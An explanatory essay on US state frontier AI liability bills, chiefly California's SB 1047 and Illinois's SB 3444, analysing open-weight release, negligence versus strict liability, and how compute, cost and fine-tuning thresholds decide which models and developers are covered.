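# Capability thresholds and safe harbors in frontier AI liability bills

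## What the bills try to deter, and why they draw lines

Frontier AI liability bills are proposed statutes that set out what developers of the most capable AI models must do before a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack on a power grid, and who pays after one. American state legislators have written several since 2024. The best known is California's SB 1047, which both houses passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Some of its successors would make developers pay for harm, one would excuse them from paying if they publish safety documents, and those that have become law mostly require disclosure and reporting.

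The bills mainly affect the decision to release a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with findings that list medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits of AI, and weapons of mass destruction among its dangers. A legislature that accepts both findings wants developers to withhold or fix dangerous models and keep releasing useful ones. It therefore has to write a statute that distinguishes the two in advance, with little experience to go on.

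### Open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the public uses the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights on the internet, where anyone can download, run, copy and modify the model. People often call such models "open source", though many developers don't publish the training data.

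A developer has more control over a closed model than over one whose weights are public. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer worried that its model may encourage vulnerable users to kill themselves. If the model is closed, the developer can watch for the behavior, retrain the model, suspend accounts and direct users to help. Once the weights are public, it cannot monitor or correct the copies. It can release a better version, but users don't have to switch to it.

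Open weights also make safeguards easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights and modest technical skill can undo this by fine-tuning, which means further training on additional data. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. Some of the resulting harm is already occurring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That harm is grave, but it differs from the mass-casualty events that the liability bills address, and it is stronger evidence of how readily people modify open models than of how likely a catastrophe is.

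Closed models have weaknesses too. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves may steal the weights. Ramakrishnan calls the protections of closed release decidedly imperfect but still thinks they are substantial, partly because a closed developer can respond to capabilities it discovers after release. Developers often do not know everything a model can do at release, and a little fine-tuning or extra software around the model can raise its performance on a task well above what their own tests found. A developer that has released the model openly cannot take such a capability back.

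SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, but this applied only to copies they controlled. Open-model advocates had said that they could never comply with a shutdown rule. TheZvi replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that they had it backwards, because the bill exempted them from a duty they could not perform and left the public with a model that nobody could switch off.

Developers have options between fully open and closed release. They can give the weights to trusted researchers and an API to everyone else, or let the operators of critical infrastructure use a model first so that they can patch their systems. Full openness has advantages, though. Outside researchers can study a model's internals, and a few large companies have less control over the technology. Any rule that discourages open release sacrifices some of these benefits.

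### How liability deters

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Economists see it as a remedy for externalities, the costs an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil applies this idea to AI. He argues that training and deploying advanced systems puts third parties at risk, and that the price of the product does not include that risk. Making developers pay for harm to others gives them a reason to take that harm into account.

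Suppose, using invented figures, that a release will earn its developer $40 million but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that costs strangers $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million. A developer that will never have to pay for the harm releases the model anyway. A developer that will have to pay expects to lose $60 million, so it holds the model back or looks for a safer way to release it. If $5 million of testing and safeguards would cut the chance of an accident to one in ten thousand, the expected harm falls to $10 million. The liable developer then pays for the safeguards and releases the model, expecting to make $25 million.

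The figures hold only if the developer can pay for the harm. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so it would consider only a tenth of the harm in the example and would release the model even without a safeguard. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that liability does little to solve public goods problems, where nobody has enough reason to pay for something everyone needs. An article in Lawfare gives tort law a subsidiary role for similar reasons, and would probably favor administrative regulation if only one could be used.

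How much harm a developer takes into account also depends on the rule under which it pays. Under **negligence**, people pay for the harm they cause if they failed to take the precautions a reasonable person would take given the risk. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is negligent, but a sober and attentive driver who hits one on a patch of unseen ice probably is not, even though the cyclist is hurt just as badly. This is already the general rule in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of SB 1047, cites the state's civil code, which makes people liable for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. AI developers have never been exempt from negligence law, so the bills adjust an existing liability, and a developer could face a ruinous negligence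 suit even in a state that had passed none of them.

**Strict liability** makes a party responsible for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A demolition crew that uses explosives pays for the neighbor's cracked wall even if it placed every charge correctly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants the same rule for frontier developers when their models cause catastrophic harm. One reason it gives is that victims cannot easily prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety choices (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

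A **safe harbor** protects a defendant from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Under federal law, for example, a grocer that donates apparently wholesome food to a charity in good faith is not liable if the food makes someone ill, unless the grocer was grossly negligent or intended harm. Legislators want grocers to donate the food rather than throw it away for fear of a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls ordinary tort liability the stick in AI policy and this kind of immunity the carrot, which a developer earns by, for example, submitting to outside audits or disclosing how it manages risk.

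In the example above, a developer that skipped the $5 million of safeguards would be negligent, because they prevent $90 million of harm on average. If it bought them and the accident happened anyway, it would owe nothing under negligence but the full damages under strict liability. Both rules lead to the same decision here, because the release earns enough to cover the remaining risk. If the release earned only $10 million, the developer would buy the safeguards and go ahead under negligence, keeping $5 million, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $5 million and would hold the model back.

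Negligence also has a gap. Courts in traffic cases ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, and they would probably ask similarly narrow questions about AI, according to a blog post from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. A court would ask whether the company used well-established safety practices, but would be unlikely to ask whether anyone should have built that kind of system when so little is known about making it safe.

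### Over-deterrence and under-deterrence

Open-source advocates object that liability will discourage open release. They argue that, given the loss of control described above, the developer of an open-weight model would be liable for the actions of strangers whom it cannot monitor or stop and from whom it often earns nothing. An essay in AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, holds that reforms built around model safeguards fall disproportionately on open models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that under negligence law, a plaintiff can always argue that a safer option was available, because a developer can always apply stronger safety measures to a closed model than to an open one. The worry has wide support in the industry, and more than 230 companies and organizations signed a letter defending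 open weights in 2026, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

The reply is that liability is meant to deter dangerous releases, so the law is working as intended when the prospect of paying for a catastrophe discourages a developer. A LawAI commentary on SB 1047 argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so building AI systems should still be profitable if they produce more social value than social cost. Releasing a model for free does not excuse carelessness either. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the idea that open models deserve special immunity to an old doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits and that courts have since discredited.

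Choi's point seems right, but the economic case is incomplete for open weights. It assumes that developers collect the value they create, and a developer that gives its model away collects very little of it. Suppose the release that earns $10 million also brings hospitals, researchers and small firms another $30 million in benefits from using the weights for free. With the safeguards in place, society is $25 million better off. Strict liability still stops the release, because the developer bears all of the harm and receives only a quarter of the benefit. Ramakrishnan builds much of his case for negligence on such externalized benefits.

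He also shows how far a general rule of strict liability for misuse would reach. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, or make sending e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. The developer would have to pay for both crimes because its model enabled them, though hardly anyone would want teaching software or e-mail tools kept off the market.

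Liability over-deters when it stops a release whose benefits to everyone exceed its expected harm, or makes the developer spend more on precautions than they are worth. It under-deters when a release goes ahead even though its expected harm exceeds those benefits, or without precautions that would have been worth their cost. The chilling objection is that liability will over-deter. Replying "That is the purpose" answers the objection only if liability deters dangerous releases and not others.

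How much safety is gained by deterring a release depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. A model that repeats a recipe from a library book adds almost none, even if the recipe is for something dangerous, so deterring its release would barely improve safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists evaluating marginal risk as one possible approach to open releases, but notes that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount and together raise the total risk a great deal. It also finds marginal risk hard to estimate before release, because it depends so much on how people later use the model.

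A legislature cannot make that estimate for every model, so it draws lines that stand in for it. Thresholds of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and cost determine which developers a bill covers. Further thresholds determine who is responsible for a modified copy. A minimum level of harm excludes ordinary injuries, and a standard of care or a safe harbor sets out what a developer can do to protect itself. Any of these can cover too much or too little. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, raised both problems, arguing that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill put strict demands on even the most basic uses of a large model.

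The two camps are closer on the principle than their rhetoric suggests. dri.es, which supports open weights, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and favored mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The camps still disagree about the level of capability at which models become dangerous and who should decide it.

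### The main bills

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model, defined as one above certain compute and cost thresholds, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. The bill would have let California's Attorney General sue for damages and civil penalties, and would have left victims' existing rights to sue unchanged. The Future of Life Institute has gone further with two template statutes for states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophes and, for open weights, extend it to foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would apply product liability law to frontier models.

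Illinois considered the opposite course in SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol, followed it and published a transparency report would not be liable for catastrophic harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill stalled, and the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page is its return to the Senate's Assignments Committee.

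Illinois did pass another bill, SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law, after California's and New York's, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, through civil penalties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025, according to Capitol News Illinois.

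| Bill | Year | Status in December 2026 | Liability for harm, or duties to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed on September 29, 2024 | Both: state suits for damages and penalties, plus published safety protocols |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Law | Duties to disclose and report |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Law | Duties to disclose and report |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 2026 | Not passed; back in the Assignments Committee since May 22, 2026 | Removes liability in exchange for disclosure |
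| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Law, signed on July 6, 2026; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties to disclose and report, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | 2026 | Template for state legislatures | Strict liability for catastrophic harm |

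## Compute and cost thresholds: how a model comes under a bill

SB 1047's main duties fell only on developers of covered models, so a company first had to work out whether it was about to build one. It had to do this before training, when there was nothing yet to test, because the duties to secure the model, to be able to shut it down and to write a safety protocol began before training did. At that stage a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use and what that will cost, and the bill used those two quantities to define a covered model.

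According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one of the main advantages of compute as a regulatory measure is that companies can estimate it before training begins. A large training run can tie up tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan it carefully. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler still call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter.

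### Estimating training compute

Training compute is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, and not a speed. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

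To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would have to train a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) tokens, or nearly 17 trillion. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model reaches the threshold. If the trillion-parameter model were trained on only 5 trillion tokens, it would use 3 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold.

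Some large models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 in one week would take about 530,000 of these chips. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the rated speed, the developer would need 1.3 million.

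SB 1047 would also have required a company operating a computing cluster to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, if the customer was using enough computing power to do so. The bill defined a cluster as having a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, about the combined speed of 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips discussed below. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days.

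The bill did not settle which stages of training count toward the total. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it in further rounds. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers repeat the later rounds so often. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In 2024 the choice made little difference, since fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute. Apart from one small robotics model, it added no more than about 14% in the cases Heim and Koessler knew. But the choice could still matter for a model near the threshold. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another tenth of that on refinement, the model would exceed the threshold only if refinement counted.

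### SB 1047's two conditions

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set two conditions for a newly trained model. Training had to take more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million. A model that met only one was not covered. (Models made by fine-tuning a covered model had their own, lower figures.)

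The second condition used a notional cost. The developer was to value the computing power at the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training, as it "reasonably assessed" that price. A developer that owned its chips or had a large discount still had to use the market average. The calculation excluded salaries, data and abandoned experiments. Because the price was fixed at the start of training, a later fall in the market could not take a model out of the bill.

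The cost of training compute would also have limited the fines. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the training compute's market cost, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million.

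To see how the conditions interact, take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed and runs at 40% of it:

- The chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.
- A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, and a model slightly above 10^26 operations is covered.
- At $1.44 an hour, it costs $100 million. Below that price, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations escapes the bill.

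The break-even price depends heavily on how well the developer uses its chips, rising from $1.08 at 30% utilization to $1.80 at 50%. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at only $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. If they were right, then when the Legislature passed the bill, the cost condition already meant that a model needed more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

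### The sum at 2026 prices

The H100 runs at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so it fits the example closely. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists its median on-demand price in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $272 million. The newer B200 rented for $7.99 an hour, but Nvidia rates it at about 2.25 times the H100's speed, so the same number of operations takes about 31 million chip-hours and costs about $247 million. On either chip, a model over the compute threshold is also well over the cost threshold.

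"Average market price" is a vague term, however. Sarı's median for H100s that customers reserve in advance was $3.26 an hour, which brings the cost down to $226 million. For the H200, a related chip, on-demand listings ran from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, more than a quarter higher.

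The gap between the transaction price and the advertised price could decide whether a model is covered. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that could train in 8-bit, still at 40% of the rated speed, would need only 35 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations. That run would cost $95 million at the transaction price, below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and $123 million at the advertised price, above it. SB 1047 let the developer assess the cost as long as the assessment was reasonable, and both figures seem reasonable.

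In 2024 many people expected compute to keep getting cheaper, and over the long run it has. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $139 million run in the example would cost less than $100 million in about a year.

For a while the rental market moved in that direction. A composite price for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One-year contracts were cheaper, with the middle half of prices between $1.45 and $2.00. The bottom of that range is almost exactly the break-even price. Then demand jumped, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, which it attributed to the popularity of Anthropic's models, the growing use of open models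 and new money raised by AI companies. By April 2026 one-year contracts cost between $2.10 and $2.70. Prices may have fallen again since then. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

A developer planning a run near the line could not have been sure, a year ahead, which side it would fall on.

### "And" in California, "or" in Illinois

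SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability, used the same two numbers. It defined a frontier model as one that either takes more than 10^26 operations to train or has a compute cost above $100 million.

A bill that joins its conditions with "and" covers a model only if it meets the harder one, while a bill that uses "or" covers any model that meets the easier one. The table shows how much training compute would bring a model under each bill as the rental price of the example's chip changes. It leaves out inflation and uses California's method to calculate a model's cost under the Illinois bill.

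| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed under SB 1047 ("and") | Operations needed under SB 3444 ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.92 | $272 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

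SB 1047's compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations as long as that much compute costs more than $100 million. Once it costs less, the threshold rises, because a developer has to buy more compute to spend $100 million. This keeps smaller companies permanently outside the bill, and it means a model of a given size, whatever it can do, eventually becomes cheap enough to train without any duties under the bill.

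The Illinois threshold, by contrast, falls when compute prices are high. At November 2026's on-demand rate, a model trained with little more than a third of 10^26 operations would qualify. The threshold never rises above 10^26 operations, however low prices go, so as compute gets cheaper, more small companies can afford to reach it and come under the definition.

Coverage under SB 1047 brought duties and penalties, so the narrow "and" in California's definition favored developers. The broad "or" in Illinois's definition also favored them, because coverage under SB 3444 could lead to immunity. SB 3444 also gave no method for pricing compute, so a company that wanted immunity could have argued for whichever calculation gave the higher figure, perhaps by counting failed runs or using an expensive cloud provider's list prices.

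### Who could move the lines

SB 1047 had different rules for its compute and cost thresholds. It required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. If the agency missed the deadline, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until it acted. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models also had to approve the regulations. The board had to include one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure security, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

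The agency's figure would have had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm. The agency would also have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause such harm. An earlier version of the bill had directed the updates at models posing the "greatest risk", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis. The change probably gave the agency more discretion, since a model can pose a significant risk without being among the most dangerous.

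The $100 million cost threshold would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, it would have reached about $134 million after ten years. Only the Legislature could have changed it in any other way. The committee offered this as reassurance that no regulator could extend the bill to small companies, since the threshold was "baked into the definition". The enacted state laws use annual revenue for a similar purpose.

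Fixing the dollar figure also took away much of the agency's power over the compute threshold. The agency could still exempt models by raising the threshold, but lowering it would have had much less effect, because the bill would still have excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. At a rental price of $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so no model trained with less compute could be covered, whatever the agency decided. The bill could have covered models just over 10^25 operations, the level used in the EU, only if the rental price had been above $14.40 an hour.

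The committee saw part of this problem. It wrote that the Legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm. This arrangement was awkward for a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, because the agency's experts could quickly raise a threshold that proved too low, but lowering one that proved too high would often have required a new statute.

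SB 3444 had no updating procedure and no adjustment for inflation, so its $100 million threshold would have become a little easier to reach every year.

### Why 10^26?

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than that amount of compute, and to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. It set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to revise these technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state bills had already adopted the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for biological models.

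One reason for choosing 10^26 was that no existing model reached it. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth as much compute, and Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported to exceed the threshold by July 2024. Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to set a threshold. A threshold above the current frontier affects only the few future models whose abilities nobody has yet seen, at the risk of missing dangerous models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier also lets regulators check developers' assurances about their newest models, which is how Heim and Koessler interpret the EU's choice of 10^25. A threshold below the frontier gives the widest safety margin but burdens the most companies for no benefit.

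Choosing the highest of these makes sense if current models are fairly safe, and the committee thought they were. It judged it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then among the most capable models, could cause a critical harm. It did not treat 10^26 as the point where danger begins. It wrote that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. It also wrote that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, in which case rigorously testing them would make little sense once far larger models existed.

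Heim and Koessler give another reason for a lower threshold. Fine-tuning, tools and other changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would, and developers may find better techniques later. They suggest that regulators could allow for this with a safety margin of about a factor of ten, so a regulator who thought that danger begins at 10^26 would set the threshold at 10^25.

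The EU can also set a lower threshold because crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company may try to show that its model poses no such risk despite its training compute. Early versions of SB 1047 had a similar provision, a "limited duty exemption" for models whose developers could give reasonable assurance that the models lacked hazardous capabilities. The committee's amendments removed it. Under the enrolled bill, a developer whose model crossed both the compute and cost thresholds would have had to carry out the duties even if it found nothing worrying in testing, although good results would have made the duties easier to meet.

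### How many models are above the line?

Training compute for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that pace, closing the tenfold gap between frontier models and the threshold would have taken about 20 months, but it took eight. The first model that the research group Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

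If SB 1047 had been in force, Grok-3 would probably have met the cost condition as well. At the end of 2024, SemiAnalysis's composite H100 price was $3.91 an hour and one-year contracts cost around $2 an hour, so 10^26 operations would have cost between $139 million and $272 million.

Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts include both open and closed models. The projections for later years may be too low, because models just above a threshold become less remarkable as the threshold falls behind the frontier. Developers are then less likely to document them, and Epoch is less likely to include them.

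Outsiders often cannot tell how much compute a developer used to train a model. When developers publish the details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When they don't, it infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores, which is much less direct. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the developer may still not disclose the amount of training data. Under SB 1047, developers would have made the first judgment about whether their models, open-weight or not, were covered. They would also have had to publish a redacted safety protocol for every covered model, so the public would have known which models developers considered covered.

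## Fine-tuning thresholds: who answers for a modified model

A covered model released with open weights soon has many versions. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model and posts the weights. A hospital fine-tunes a copy on medical records for $50,000. A rival laboratory continues the training with another $100 million of compute and produces a much more capable model. A criminal group modifies a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The company cannot stop any of this and may never learn that these versions exist.

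A bill that puts duties on "the developer" needs a rule for modified copies of a model. If the original developer is responsible for every copy, it is responsible even for one that a rival spent $100 million modifying. If everyone who modifies a model is responsible for the result, a hospital that fine-tunes one has to write a safety protocol about biological weapons. If the original developer's responsibility ends once somebody changes the weights, it covers very little, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can change it first. SB 1047 therefore had to distinguish a modified copy from a new model.

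### How the line moved

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between its introduction on February 7, 2024, and its enrollment on September 3. The fine-tuning threshold changed at least three times, all that summer.

Before June, SB 1047 treated any copy of a model, modified or not, as a "derivative model". The only exception was an "entirely independently trained" model. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, all the requirements fell on the original developer, so people who built on an existing model had no obligations under the bill.

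That wording could have made the releaser responsible for a later model built mostly with someone else's money. It would also have let a company spend hundreds of millions of dollars further training a small open-weight model and then argue that the result was a derivative. The bill's main duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, so neither that company nor the small model's developer, which had never trained a covered model, would have had to meet them.

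Under a percentage threshold introduced in the California Legislature's June 5 text, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the line was 2.5 × 10^25. TheZvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this a big improvement and explained the rationale that a developer that did most of the work should bear the consequences. Fine-tuners cannot calculate the threshold without knowing how much compute the original used, so the text also required developers who made fine-tuning possible to supply the necessary information.

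The June 5 text defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not explain whether fine-tuners should count the original developer's compute. If someone added 30% more compute to a model trained with 10^26 operations, the result was no longer a derivative under the percentage threshold. But they had performed only 3 × 10^25 operations themselves, so it was unclear whether they had any obligations under the bill.

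The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in its June 18 analysis. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least that many operations would create a new covered model, and fine-tuning with fewer would create a derivative. The next version of the bill is dated June 20, and the law firm Foley (2024) described the same threshold in the July 3 text. Fine-tuners now had to count only their own operations.

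Under the new threshold, a fine-tuner would have become answerable for a modified model only by using roughly three times as much compute on the modification as developers had used to train the most advanced models of June 2024 from scratch. The threshold also did not scale with the original model's training compute. It was 30% of the compute used to train the smallest possible covered model, but only 3% of the compute for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

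Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, announced the last change on August 15, after letters from Anthropic and others. A fine-tuned model would now count as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning compute also cost more than $10 million. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this as permanent protection for open-source developers, because no agency could change the dollar figure. If several people modified a model in turn, each had to reach the whole threshold alone, so earlier fine-tuning did not count toward the total of someone who downloaded the model later. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to deal with people who split a large run between them to escape the bill.

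The next printed version appeared on August 19, and the fine-tuning clauses in the August 22 version are identical to those in the enrolled bill.

### What the $10 million test added

At 2024 prices the dollar test made almost no difference. On the example chip used above, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost less than $10 million only if the chip rents for under $0.48 an hour. They cost about $42 million at $2 an hour and about $82 million at November 2026's on-demand price of $3.92. TheZvi presumed that the cost would be below $10 million by January 2027, which now looks badly wrong.

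The test mattered more because, like the $100 million threshold, it limited how far the Government Operations Agency could usefully lower the compute figure. At $3.92 an hour, $10 million buys about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold to about an eighth of its original level, but because of the $10 million minimum, cutting it further would not have covered any more people.

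Under the bill, a fine-tuner would have become a developer, responsible for the resulting model, only if it spent more than $10 million and also met the compute test. At 2026 prices, a company could have spent $50 million or more on fine-tuning without becoming a developer. Many summaries gave the impression that spending more than $10 million was enough. TheZvi's guide mentions only the cost test near the top and adds the compute test further down.

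### Four cases under the enrolled text

The California Legislature's enrolled bill divides the matter among three definitions in section 22602:

- **Covered model, subdivision (e).** Fine-tuning a covered model creates a new covered model if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and that compute costs more than $10 million.
- **Covered model derivative, subdivision (f).** This includes an unmodified copy, a copy modified by some means other than fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software. It also includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million.
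- **Developer, subdivision (i).** This is whoever performs the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one with more compute and money than subdivision (e) specifies.

The table applies the definitions literally to four invented cases, with prices chosen to cover every combination of the two tests. The last column shows who would be responsible on TheZvi's reading.

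| Fine-tuning of a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations? | Over $10 million? | Literal status of the result | Responsible on TheZvi's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of compute | No | No | Neither a covered model nor a derivative | Original developer |
| 2 × 10^25 operations for $12 million | No | Yes | Derivative | Original developer |
| 4 × 10^25 operations for $15 million | Yes | Yes | New covered model | Fine-tuner |
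| 4 × 10^25 operations for $8 million | Yes | No | Neither a covered model nor a derivative | Original developer |

The $50,000 case is odd because the definition of a derivative, read literally, excluded it. Almost all fine-tuning is small, so on that reading the definition left out nearly every fine-tuned model. The omission looks like a mistake, because the definition did include unmodified copies.

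The mistake probably dates from the August amendment. The July text separated covered models from derivatives without a gap or overlap, because fine-tuning either reached 3 × 10^25 operations or did not. The amendment then added the same $10 million cost condition to both definitions. This narrowed the definition of a covered model, as intended, but the definition of a derivative should have widened to include fine-tuning that fell short on either compute or cost. Instead, derivatives also had to meet the cost condition.

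Descriptions of the clause from the sponsors' side leave out the gap. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Like Calvin, it says that a person who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning is not a developer and has no obligations, which is consistent with the enrolled text. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a briefing for journalists, also follows the text in treating fine-tuned models above both thresholds as new covered models. TheZvi's statement that the original developer remained responsible for everything smaller fairly describes the bill's purpose, but the definition of a derivative does not fully achieve that purpose.

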